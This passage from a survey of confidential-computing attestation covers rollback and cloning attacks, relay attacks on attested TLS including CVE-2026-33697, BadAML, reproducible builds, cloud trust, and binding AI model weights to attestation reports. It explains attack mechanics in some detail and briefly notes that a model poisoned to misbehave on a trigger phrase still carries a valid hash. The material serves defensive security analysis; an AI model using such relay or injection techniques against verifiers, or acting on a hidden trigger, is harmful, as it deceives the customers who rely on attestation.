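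An ordinary crash can also look like an attack. Suppose the program raises the counter from 7 to 8 and the power fails before it saves version 8. The disk still contains version 7, as if someone had restored it. If the program saved first, it would have to accept a version one ahead of the counter, and an attacker could crash it repeatedly at that point and choose among several different version 8s. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that the known solutions need either modified hardware or operations that always give the same result when repeated.

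*Trust Management as a Service* avoids most counter increments. Its service increments the counter once at startup and updates the database's version to match when it shuts down properly. This makes updates fast, but after a crash the two numbers don't match and the service won't restart by itself.

A counter also belongs to one server. The method in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) therefore moves the counter's value along with the program, and stops the migration if the new server doesn't load the value correctly.

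Nimble replaces the hardware counter with several small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE. The endorsers keep in memory a fingerprint of the latest state. When an application restarts, it sends a nonce, and a quorum of endorsers must sign the nonce and the fingerprint together. Reads take under 3 milliseconds. Writes to storage replicated across regions take about 30 milliseconds, at roughly 3,000 writes a second.

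Nimble keeps working if a minority of endorsers crash. Replacing endorsers is risky because a dishonest provider could try to start a new group from an old state. Angel and colleagues wrote a protocol to prevent this and formally proved that its core is safe. However, they exclude physical attacks, and an interposer that makes a processor read stale memory might be able to rewind the endorsers themselves.

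Nimble detects a rollback but requires changes to the application. Rollbaccine instead copies disk writes to other machines, so unmodified software can recover the lost data. In most tests it reduced performance by at most 19%, but a mail-server workload that constantly forced data to disk had 2.7 times the latency. Rollbaccine doesn't correct software that saves its state too late. If the PIN service checks a guess before the new count is safely on disk, an attacker can crash it before the count is saved and guess again, without restoring an old copy of the disk.

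Replicas that keep their state on disk are also vulnerable to rollback. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, worked out how many rollback failures a replicated store can tolerate, and designed a way for replicas to recover without counters or durable storage. Administrators sometimes have good reason to restore an old version, for instance after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues for allowing these rollbacks in a form others can audit.

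### Two copies of one service

An operator can show clients outdated data without restoring anything by running two copies of the same program. Both pass attestation with fresh nonces, and both can open the same sealed data because they run the same program on the same chip. If Alice changes a record in one copy, Bob can still read the old value from the other, and SGX doesn't let a client tell the copies apart.

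Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including nine of the 14 databases. Three of the vulnerable applications already used monotonic counters against rollback. A proposed fix for BI-SGX, one of the vulnerable applications, would have numbered each saved item with a counter. But an attacker could let two copies of the application raise the counter before either read it. Both would then read the same value and save different data under the same number.

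Copies of a privacy proxy can also undermine anonymity. The proxy mixes many users' requests so that an observer can't tell who sent which. If the operator gives each user a separate copy, no user's requests are mixed with anyone else's, but every user still sees a valid report.

One defence is to limit the number of copies of an enclave. The RISC-V design in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) has a trusted monitor that will not start more than a set number of enclaves with the same identity. Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster for SGX, which has no such monitor. CloneBuster lets an enclave detect a clone of itself by checking whether the two push each other's data out of the processor's cache. In tests, it scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms.

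Both methods check for copies on only one machine, so if a key server gives the same key to every machine with an approved measurement, the operator can run the second copy on another machine. To prevent this, either someone the operator doesn't control must keep a record of which copy is current, or clients must trust each other enough to compare what they see. Briongos and colleagues observe that such trusted third parties are hard to find in practice.

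## Relay: presenting a report from another machine

A relay attacker uses a genuine machine elsewhere to answer the verifier's challenge, so they don't have to forge anything or save old reports.

### The cuckoo attack

Parno called this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008). Suppose Alice wants to know whether her PC is infected before she types a password into it. She has a trusted device, such as a phone, that can check reports from the PC's TPM. The phone sends a nonce, and malware on the PC forwards it over the internet to a machine the attacker owns. That machine has a genuine TPM and is running the approved software, so its TPM signs the nonce and the correct measurements. The malware passes the report to the phone, which accepts it, and Alice types her password into the infected PC.

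The nonce shows only that some TPM signed the report after the phone requested it, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms only that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Neither identifies the computer that the TPM is in.

Parno expressed the problem in predicate logic. His model needs a rule for deciding which TPM is in which computer, and the only one available in practice was

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

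In words, if computer *c* claims to contain TPM *t*, then it does. Alice's PC is physically secure, so she can trust a TPM inside it, and therefore her PC. But the same TPM is in the attacker's machine, which isn't physically secure, so she can't trust the TPM or her PC. The contradiction comes from letting a suspect computer identify its own TPM.

Cutting off the PC's network access doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker owns the second machine and can extract its TPM's key and build it into the malware. Measuring the response time doesn't work either, because TPMs at the time took half a second or more to produce a signature, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

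Parno's better proposals give Alice another way to identify the TPM, such as a dedicated port to the chip or a barcode on the case containing a hash of the TPM's public key. A cloud customer can't inspect the server's case but has an encrypted connection to the server. Most defences against relay try to tie the report to that connection.

### Where attested TLS puts the report

Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, describe the goal as a guarantee that the connection actually ends inside the TEE. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, which works roughly like this:

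1. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends X = g^x, together with a random number.
2. The server picks a secret number *y* and sends Y = g^y. Both sides can now compute the shared secret g^(xy).
3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key.
4. The server signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
5. Both sides confirm that they saw the same messages, and derive the keys for the data that will follow.
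6. The client sends its data.

In a toy version, all the arithmetic is modulo 23 and g = 5. The client picks *x* = 6 and sends X = 5^6 = 8, and the server picks *y* = 15 and sends Y = 5^15 = 19. The client computes 19^6 and the server computes 8^15, and both get 2, the shared secret. With numbers as large as those used in practice, an eavesdropper who sees X and Y can't work out the secret.

The server's signature in step 4 prevents an attacker from substituting their own Y. Normally, a certificate authority has also confirmed that the server's public key belongs to the domain name the client asked for.

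Attested TLS adds a report to this exchange. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, classify the designs by when the attester signs it:

| Placement | When the chip signs | What *d* typically covers | What a valid report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Before step 1 | The server's public key | A genuine machine vouched for this key at some earlier time |
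| During the handshake | Between steps 1 and 3 | The server's public key and the client's nonce | A genuine machine vouched for this key after the client asked |
| After the handshake | After step 5 | The client's nonce and a value derived from the connection's secrets | A genuine machine is at the other end of this connection |

Attestation before the handshake does not change the TLS protocol but can require certificate authorities to change how they issue certificates. Attestation during the handshake requires invasive changes to TLS, but, as *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* explains, the client knows whether it is talking to a TEE before any application data flows. Attestation after the handshake changes neither TLS nor the certificates, but the application has to run the check and hold back its data until the check succeeds.

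### Diversion to a different server

An ordinary certificate identifies whose server the client has reached, while a report identifies the software the server runs. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols that replace the certificate with the report: Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and an IETF draft that attests during it. In both, the server signs the handshake with a temporary key that only the report authenticates. The client can therefore verify that it has reached a genuine machine with approved software, but not whose machine it is.

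This allows diversion, in which an attacker steers the connection to a different machine with the same measurement. The measurement doesn't include the server's name, so the attacker can even send the client to a different data centre (Usama and Peg, 2026).

Diversion does the most damage when the attacker can also break into the other machine or imitate it. According to the draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and access to the attestation key of any one machine in the world. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an approved program at a large cloud provider, and the attacker has taken an attestation key from an old server in a garage. The attacker redirects the hospital's connection to a laptop and uses the stolen key to sign a report containing the approved measurement. The hospital then sends the records to the laptop, even though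 the provider's own servers remain secure.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that diversion matters only if it leads to a machine that is open to physical attack, because any other machine with the same measurement protects the data equally well. This is mostly right for confidentiality, but a customer who must keep data in one country would also object to diversion to a well-guarded data centre in another.

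The simplest fix is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the report to it. An IETF draft on use cases calls for this, along with a cryptographic link between the report and an identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine. A relay attacker would then also need the provider's certificate key.

### Relay during the handshake

Fixing diversion doesn't prevent relay. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet started from a protocol in which the diversion flaw was already fixed and looked for ways to make a client accept another machine's report.

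The researchers used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol. ProVerif treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, and lets the attacker read, block, change and invent messages. Researchers can also give the attacker a particular secret, such as a leaked key, and see which attacks that makes possible. The method finds errors in a protocol's logic, but not programming mistakes or weak ciphers.

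The researchers defined a secure link between report and connection with this condition:

Client(*ev*, *a*) ∧ Server(*ev*, *b*) → *a* = *b*

Here *ev* is the report, *a* is the secret that the client associates with it, and *b* is the secret that the attested server associates with it. If both sides are using the same report, they must also have the same secret. The study tests three versions of the condition:

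- G1 requires the same shared secret g^(xy).
- G2 requires the same key for the client's handshake messages. This key depends on the shared secret and on the opening messages from both sides.
- G3 requires the same key for the client's application data, which depends on all the messages up to the end of the server's handshake.

G3 implies G2, and G2 implies G1. G3 matters most to a customer because its key protects the data they send.

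G1 can fail with the toy numbers. The client sends X = 8, and the attacker forwards it to the genuine server, which picks *y* = 15 and computes the secret 2. The attacker passes on the server's report but replaces the server's Y with their own, picking 3 as their secret number and sending the client 5^3, which is 10 modulo 23. The client computes 10^6 = 6, and the attacker gets the same result from 8^3. The client associates the report with 6, the genuine server associates it with 2, and the attacker can read whatever the client encrypts.

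The researchers tested seven choices for the report's data field *d*. In the table, the TLS nonce is the random number in step 1, and the attestation nonce is a separate random number for the report. The early exporter is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

| What *d* covers | Where developers used it | What a relay requires, apart from interception and a genuine machine that answers |
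|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's original design | Nothing more |
| Attestation nonce | No product listed | Nothing more |
| Early exporter | No product listed | Nothing more |
| Server's public key | No product listed | The matching private key |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed | Nothing more |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design | The matching private key |
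| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft | The matching private key |

All seven mechanisms allow relay. Sardar (2026) reported in a mailing-list summary of the work that none met even G1. The nonces and the early exporter contain no secret shared by the two ends, so an attacker can pass them along. The public key restricts the attacker only while the private key stays private.

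The study's claims cover only connections in which the server authenticates itself and the client does not. They exclude handshakes based on a key that both sides already share.

### What the attacker must already hold

Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, shows how much a relay can require. Its developers describe their original protocol in *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina. The client sends a 64-byte nonce. The server, running in a confidential virtual machine, generates a new key pair for each connection and obtains a report with

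*d* = SHA3-512(public key, nonce)

The server puts the report into its certificate. The client recomputes the hash, checks the report and accepts the connection.

To attack this design, the adversary intercepts the client's opening message and forwards the nonce to the genuine server. The server returns a certificate with a valid report, and the adversary copies the private key for that certificate. They then run their own key exchange with the client and sign it with the copied key. The signature makes the exchange appear to come from the attested server, although the private key doesn't itself decrypt any traffic.

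The adversary doesn't need the chip's attestation key, but does need to get the server's connection key before the client times out. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that this limits the danger, because an attacker would normally have to break the TEE's memory isolation first, and the protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. They still accept the finding, because the protocol's security depends entirely on that assumption.

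Sakurai makes a stronger version of the argument. He excludes bugs in the customer's own software, because TEEs don't claim to protect against them. He also excludes flaws in the trusted computing base, since verifiers can detect the known ones and unknown ones defeat the TEE anyway. In his view, that leaves physical attack as the only way to get the key, so proof that a trustworthy organisation controls the machine would prevent relay too.

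In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) reply that connection keys can also leak in other ways. Software inside the virtual machine generates these keys. Its random number generator might be faulty, or an operator might restore an earlier copy of the machine, so that the generator produces the same keys again. Somebody might also supply the key from outside the TEE. The chip signs *d* without interpreting it, so its signature can be valid even when the key is predictable.

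Their example of weak randomness is CVE-2025-62626. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, the RDSEED instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Developers can configure OpenSSL to take its initial randomness from the processor, so this flaw could in principle weaken connection keys. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that it breaks any particular attested TLS product.

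The answer is convincing for software faults, because a bug that leaks one signing key is a much smaller failure than a complete break of the TEE, and a good protocol should limit the damage. Weak randomness is a less convincing argument for changing the binding, because the same software usually generates the secret *y* too. An attacker who can predict *y* can compute the shared secret and read the traffic, even if the report covers that secret.

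### The response and the severity scores

The researchers first notified a vendor on 7 October 2025, and Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026. CVE-2026-33697 followed on 26 March 2026. The public record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, covers CoCoS versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware.

In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation, and one of the affected IETF drafts was withdrawn. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast the same month. Privasys, another vendor, published its advisories in September, archived its handshake-based code and moved to attestation after the handshake. According to the September draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

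The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay attack. Sardar reports that the review didn't use formal methods. Such a review can find many other faults, but relay is easy to miss because each check works as intended.

The IETF's TLS group already had a process for formal analysis. Sardar (2026) describes the newer SEAT group, which handles attested connections, as the first in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter. SEAT is still considering competing proposals. A revised draft for attestation during the handshake adds a second check afterwards, but the researchers argue that its new handshake binding contains no shared secret and so doesn't stop relay. Sardar also co-wrote the rival draft for attestation after the handshake, so he may not be impartial when he calls the competing approach unnecessary. This doesn't weaken the formal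 results, which others have reproduced.

The CVE has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's copy of the record (2026), the attack needs local access and some privileges and is highly complex, but its impact on confidentiality and integrity is high. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out that Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, also scored 7.5. But anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed directly, while the Cocos attack requires someone to extract a key from a TEE first.

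They also compare the score with 5.9 for Fabricked and no score for TEE.fail, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't support that ranking. TEE.fail has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks, but it is one way an attacker could get the key that a relay needs.

The 14 published entries they count also cover fewer than 14 separate relay flaws. Three describe the same Cocos flaw, as an advisory, a CVE and that CVE's entry in the European database. Five are Privasys advisories for the same type of missing binding in different pieces of software. One of the entries with a critical score concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which is a serious problem but not a relay. Another concerns a simple implementation error that let Cocos AI, on AMD machines, accept a report whose field *d* was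 empty or missing.

### Tying the report to the connection

The most direct repair is attestation after the handshake, which Sardar also recommends against replay. Both ends derive the value that the report covers through a TLS function called an exporter. The exchange works as follows:

1. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake, including the usual certificate check.
2. The client sends a nonce over the encrypted connection.
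3. Each side derives the same value *E* from the connection's secrets.
4. The attested software asks the chip for a report in which *d* is a hash of the nonce and *E*.
5. The client compares *d* with a hash of its nonce and its own *E*, and sends its data only if they match.

A relay attacker has one connection to the client and another to the genuine server. In the toy example, the secret is 6 on the first connection and 2 on the second. The client computes *E* from 6 and the genuine server computes it from 2, so the check fails. Stealing the server's certificate key doesn't help the attacker, because the genuine software still reports on its own connection. The attested software must compute *E* itself, because an attacker could supply a matching value if the software accepted one from outside.

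An IETF draft specifies this approach using exported authenticators, an existing method for exchanging credentials over an open TLS connection. Sardar and colleagues listed no known attacks on it in March 2026. That is encouraging, but researchers have had less time to find attacks on a new protocol than on an established one. The approach also suits long connections, because a service that needs repeated attestation must run it after the handshake anyway, and building it into the handshake as well adds complexity for little benefit.

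The researchers proposed changing the server's signature message so that attestation during the handshake meets G2. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, announced that Cocos AI had adopted a design at that level. But the key in G2 protects only the end of the handshake, not the customer's data. The researchers believe that attestation during the handshake cannot meet G3 unless designers give up other properties of TLS.

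*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system called TLSLatch. The TLSLatch report covers the server's Y for the current connection, which shows that the matching secret *y* came from inside the TEE. A component on the client's machine holds back outgoing data until the report passes verification. TLSLatch requires no changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates.

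Their analysis explains what TLSLatch gains. An attacker can impersonate an attested service in two ways:

service credential + access to a machine that the client's policy accepts → success

service credential + a copy of the secret that the report vouches for → success

In designs that attest the certificate's key, the credential and the secret are the same key, so an attacker who steals it can use the second route. In TLSLatch, the secret is *y*, which changes with every connection and can't be derived from the certificate key. An attacker can still use the first route if they have the service credential and an accepted machine that they can read.

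In tests on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, TLSLatch completed 1 KB requests in 57–66% less time than a gateway that wraps the client's TLS connection in a second encrypted tunnel. For 64 MB requests, it took 44–82% less time than the client for Alibaba's confidential AI service, which adds its own encryption. Both competitors encrypt the data twice, so these results don't show how TLSLatch compares with a simple check after the handshake.

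Other proposals protect the connection key instead. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* suggests moving it to a more privileged layer of the virtual machine, so that the customer's operating system never holds it. Reddy (2026) proposed an IETF draft because verifiers often check the report and the private key separately, which could let an attacker substitute a different key. These measures make theft or substitution harder but don't tie the report to a particular connection.

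*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses relay between programs that should be on the same machine. Two Intel SGX enclaves signed with the same developer key can derive a shared secret that differs on every machine. One enclave can therefore reject evidence that a malicious application obtained from another machine.

None of these bindings helps against a stolen attestation key, because the thief can sign a report that contains the correct *E*. Preventing this requires knowing which machines the service's operator controls.

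### The borrowed NVIDIA report

Relay also works against a component inside a server, because an NVIDIA GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes.

In TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used relay against dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in Intel TDX virtual machines. They forged the CPU report with the Intel key they had extracted. When a verifier also asked for proof of a confidential GPU, they presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. They attacked two applications built on dstack, one for hosting Jupyter notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

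Adding the virtual machine's public key to the GPU's nonce wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker could send the combined value to the distant GPU.

A better link would use the secret that the GPU shares with the driver in the virtual machine. The GPU would compute a value from that secret and include it in its report, and the virtual machine would put the same value in the CPU's report. A verifier could then confirm that the GPU and the virtual machine had set up a session with each other. This would stop an attacker from presenting a report from a GPU that is working for someone else.

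Including a value from the GPU session in the CPU report wouldn't stop an attacker who owns a confidential GPU and can forge CPU reports. They could run a driver on an unprotected computer, set up a real session with the GPU and copy the resulting value into the forged report. To rule this out, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of which CPU and GPU are in the same server, signed by whoever controls that server.

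## What the measurement leaves out and what verifiers get wrong

If a report is true, current and tied to the right connection, the phone in the toy example can confirm that the server loaded software with measurement 7F3A, but not what that software does. The server may also have loaded things that nobody measured, such as settings from the host or the model's weights.

### From source code to an accepted hash

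Nobody can turn a hash back into a program, so to find out what the program with hash 7F3A does, someone has to read the source code, build it and check that the result has the same hash.

Matching a hash to source code requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same file (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026, *They don't care about this*). Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because a compiler may write the date or a folder name into the program, and another computer may process the files in a different order. Two untampered builds of the same source code then have different hashes, and an auditor can't tell from the hashes whether the difference is a harmless timestamp or a backdoor.

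Suppose the operator publishes the source code for version 1.4 of its server. An auditor could get from there to an accepted hash like this:

1. Read the source code and the build instructions, and confirm that nothing in them saves users' messages.
2. Download the compiler and libraries that the instructions name, and compare each one with a hash listed there.
3. Build the program with the date and folder name that the instructions prescribe.
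4. Run the measurement tool for that type of TEE on the result, which gives 7F3A.
5. Sign a statement that version 1.4 has the measurement 7F3A. This is a signed reference value.

The phone's developer checks the auditor's signature and adds 7F3A to the phone's list. If the operator secretly adds the line that saves messages, the server reports 02B1, which no auditor can reproduce from the published code. Ordinary users don't have to do this themselves, because a few skilled people can do it for everyone.

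Few projects let outsiders reproduce a measurement from source code. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 TEE deployments, most of them from a list of open-source SGX projects and the rest from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. Only 27 provided both source code and a measurement. The researchers reproduced ten of those measurements, but three required unpublished information from the developers. An outsider with only the public documentation could therefore check seven of the 115 deployments, or 6%. The sample leans towards SGX projects, so the figure may not apply to large AI services. Of the 12 SGX developers the researchers interviewed, only one called reproducibility a priority.

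A company with secret code can't let outsiders rebuild it, but it can build the program inside a TEE. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the build machine hashes the private source code and the build settings, builds the program, and obtains a report in which

*d* = H(h_source, h_settings, *m*)

Here *m* is the finished program's measurement. A verifier receives the three values and the report, but not the code. An auditor who has read the code in confidence can confirm that its hash is h_source. The company may also want to check the build machine before trusting it with secret code, so *Kettle* (2026) publishes a reproducible measurement of its build machine with each release.

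These attested builds are only as reliable as the build machine's report. Someone with a stolen attestation key could certify a backdoored program as the product of clean source code. Reproducible builds are safer in this respect because anyone can repeat them on an ordinary computer.

Two programs that check each other can't each contain the other's hash, because adding a hash to one program changes that program's own hash. In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), each program instead reconstructs the other's source code while running, builds it and computes the expected measurement. This too requires a reproducible build.

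Verifiers also have to decide whose reference values to accept. A verifier that accepts anything signed by the developer, as SGX's MRSIGNER register allows, has to trust the developer not to sign a backdoor. Spina and colleagues worry that a customer's employee who is allowed to deploy software could install a modified kernel. They therefore let only the platform's vendor, not the customer, set the reference values for the kernel and monitoring tools.

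### Public logs of approved software

A dishonest service owner might target a single user. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which checks attestation reports before it looks up a user's contacts. The app contains the list of acceptable measurements, so Signal could in theory give one user a version that accepts a malicious server.

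A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that the owner can add to, but nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. Clients refuse any measurement that isn't in the log, so the owner would have to publish the malicious version where anyone might find it. Apple keeps such a log of its server software, and Google uses logs in federated learning.

Most logs combine their entries into a tree of hashes. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree is

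root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and H(*a*, *b*), and the client recomputes the root. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes. Changing an old entry would change the root. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one person a different root from everyone else, so clients or independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

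Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues apply this to domain names. Their system registers a server under a name only if its report satisfies a public policy, and logs the policies, reports and certificates. Ordinary browsers don't check any of this, but they benefit as long as some other clients do and can expose cheating. The log doesn't show whether the software is safe, and a backdoor can go unnoticed for years if nobody inspects the entries.

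### BadAML and other unmeasured inputs

*undeSErVed trust* showed that the measurement in AMD's older SEV did not depend on the order of the memory blocks. An attacker could therefore rearrange the blocks of an approved program to change what it did without changing its measurement.

On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, which starts the operating system. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have extended the measurement by reserving space in the firmware for hashes of the kernel, the initial disk and the startup options. The firmware checks each component against its hash. Because the hashes are measured with the firmware, a different kernel produces a different measurement.

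This still leaves out some of what the host supplies. A virtual machine needs a description of its processors, memory and devices, which the host provides in ACPI tables, a standard format for hardware information. Some of these tables contain small programs, written in a language called AML, that the guest's kernel runs.

Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *BadAML*, showed that a malicious host can use AML programs to take over a confidential virtual machine. These programs can read and write the guest's memory, including the encrypted part, because the processor treats them as part of the guest's kernel. The host can use them to rewrite the operating system. If the measurement doesn't cover the tables that contain these programs, the attestation report stays the same. The attack requires no interposer, stolen key or flaw in the chip, and the researchers demonstrated it on both Linux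 and Windows.

The original BadAML researchers didn't control the hosts at commercial clouds, so they loaded the malicious table from inside the guest. In *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, Meyer (2026) passed a malicious table from a host to a guest instead. He works on Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in confidential virtual machines, and used the company's own setup. The table's code overwrote a test file in the guest's private memory. Both demonstrations used an uncompressed initial disk, which made the tampering easier.

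Contrast was vulnerable on AMD but not on Intel TDX, according to Corgea's copy of the security advisory, *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*. On TDX, the guest's firmware measures the tables into a runtime register, RTMR 0, but this protects the guest only if the verifier checks that register.

Measuring the ACPI tables also creates work for the verifier, because their contents depend on the machine's configuration. With five memory sizes, four processor counts and six combinations of devices, each software release could have 120 versions of the tables, and someone would have to audit each one. Turning ACPI off avoids the problem, but the guest then can't shut down normally or find all its processors and devices.

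Takekoshi and colleagues propose a sandbox that lets AML code access only unencrypted memory, which the host can read and change anyway. In their tests on 18 configurations from AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, the sandbox stopped the attack without blocking legitimate AML code. Each memory access by AML code took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but such accesses are few and occur mostly at startup.

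Meyer chose the sandbox for Contrast. AMD recommends measuring or sanitising the tables and points to the COCONUT-SVSM project, but Meyer says it isn't ready for production and that clouds don't generally offer it. Foing's patch *ACPI: block AML access to confidential VM private memory* (2026) would add a similar guard to the standard Linux kernel. The sandbox is part of the guest's kernel, so a verifier can require it by removing the measurements of older kernels from the approved list.

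### What Google Cloud, Azure and AWS reveal

Customers of the large clouds usually have to accept some software that the provider chose. Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major provider controls critical parts of the software customers have to trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by the Ritual employee quoted earlier, describes the situation in roughly the first half of 2026.

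Google publishes its virtual firmware as a compiled program and signs its measurement. Customers can confirm that their machine started Google's firmware, but they can't rebuild it, because Google hasn't published the source code and uses its own build tools. Google also doesn't publish signed reference values for the ACPI tables, so a TDX customer on Google Cloud may see a measurement of the tables but have nothing to compare it with. Google was reportedly working on a way to link reports to its own machines, which would show where a machine is but wouldn't show what its firmware does.

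Azure puts a layer of Microsoft software, the paravisor, between the hardware and the customer's operating system. On TDX, the launch measurement covers the paravisor. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM, which holds the measurements of the customer's system. Those measurements are therefore only as trustworthy as the paravisor. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code but no reproducible build, so outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches the published code. Microsoft's FAQ calls the TDX boot attestation process "opaque to the user".

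AWS offers two products, Nitro Enclaves and SEV-SNP machines. Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's own hypervisor for isolation and don't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do. AWS signs a single document containing the measurements, which is easy to check but offers no protection against AWS itself. Eisoldt and colleagues found that AWS publishes the firmware's source code and a reproducible build for its SEV-SNP machines. The Ritual employee concludes that customers of all three clouds have to trust the operator, but his comparison covers only Nitro on AWS and omits the SEV-SNP service, whose boot firmware is more open than either competitor's.

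Customers who want to choose all the software themselves can rent a whole server. The hosting company OVH announced TDX servers of this kind in 2024, with no proprietary firmware of its own in the attestation chain.

### Model weights, prompts and tools

An AI service can run the approved software and still use a different model from the one it advertises. Inference software loads the weights as data after launch, so the launch measurement is the same whichever model it loads.

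Hashing the weights too is the obvious remedy, but Spina and colleagues reject this for startup because weight files can exceed 100 GB and the delay would be unacceptable. At 2 GB a second, hashing 100 GB would take 50 seconds, which might be tolerable for a server that runs for weeks but not for one that starts on demand.

Their draft uses authenticated encryption instead. The model's owner encrypts the weights *W* with a key *K*, which produces the ciphertext *C* and a short tag *T*:

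(*C*, *T*) = Enc_K(*W*)

On decryption, the software recomputes the tag and stops if it doesn't match. The check adds little time, because the software has to read and decrypt the whole file anyway. The weights become tied to the measurement in three steps:

1. The server sends a report to the owner's key server.
2. The key server checks the report and releases *K* only to approved software.
3. The software decrypts the weights, and rejects the file if anyone without *K* has altered it.

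Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing. It protects equally well against a cloud provider who tampers with the file, but not against the model's owner, who has *K* and can encrypt any other model with it. A company that sells access to a large model could quietly switch to a cheaper one at busy times. Both files would decrypt correctly, and the customer would see the same approved measurement. An attacker could also restore an older version of the weights if the owner encrypted both versions with the same key.

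The draft also recommends recording a digest of the weights as attestation evidence, and customers should insist on this. The software can compute a hash h_W while it decrypts the file and add it to a runtime register or to the report's data field:

*d* = H(public key, nonce, h_W)

A customer who knows the hash of the advertised model can then detect the switch. This works only if the measured software computes h_W correctly and uses the same weights to answer requests, so somebody has to inspect that part of its source code.

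Other files can change a model's behaviour as much as its weights do. One example is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. The draft calls for a signed manifest covering the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. The manifest could also list adapters. System prompts and safety filters should be in separate files so that the machine can hash each one when loading it.

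Many services look up documents from outside sources while answering a question, and these sources are harder to measure. The draft requires a signed list of approved sources and an alarm if the software connects to any other. But a list that gives only a database's address doesn't show what the database contained when the service used it. Tools that run on other servers raise the same difficulty, because the report doesn't cover those servers.

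Even a complete list of hashes wouldn't show how the model behaves, because a hash only identifies a file. If someone poisoned the training data so that the model misbehaves on a certain phrase, the poisoned model still has a valid hash, and every report about it can be true. Spina and colleagues put poisoned training data and malicious prompts outside the scope of attestation. Approved source code may also contain bugs, but an auditor can at least read it, while nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights.

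A hash lets people connect a server to earlier tests of the same model. If a laboratory has tested the model with hash h_W, its results are relevant to a server that reports h_W, provided the server uses the same prompts, settings and tools.

### Fields that verifiers skip

A verifier with all the right reference values can still miss a warning elsewhere in the report, such as a sign that an enclave is in debug mode. An SGX enclave has the same measurement whether or not debug mode is on, and the report records the mode in a separate field. A verifier that compares only the measurement will therefore send secrets to a debug-mode enclave, which the operator can read. Spina and colleagues require verifiers to check this field, set a minimum firmware version, and withdraw trust at once if either check fails. Real products contain similar mistakes, such as the Cocos AI error with the field *d*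 on AMD machines.

Attackers can also target the verifier's own code. The verifier reads certificates and reports that an attacker may have written, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that it often does this with plug-ins that use large C and C++ libraries, in which memory errors are common. A bug in the plug-in for one type of chip can let an attacker take over the verifier and approve machines of every type. The number of plug-ins also grows quickly. For example, Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on Azure as separate platforms from the same technologies on ordinary servers.

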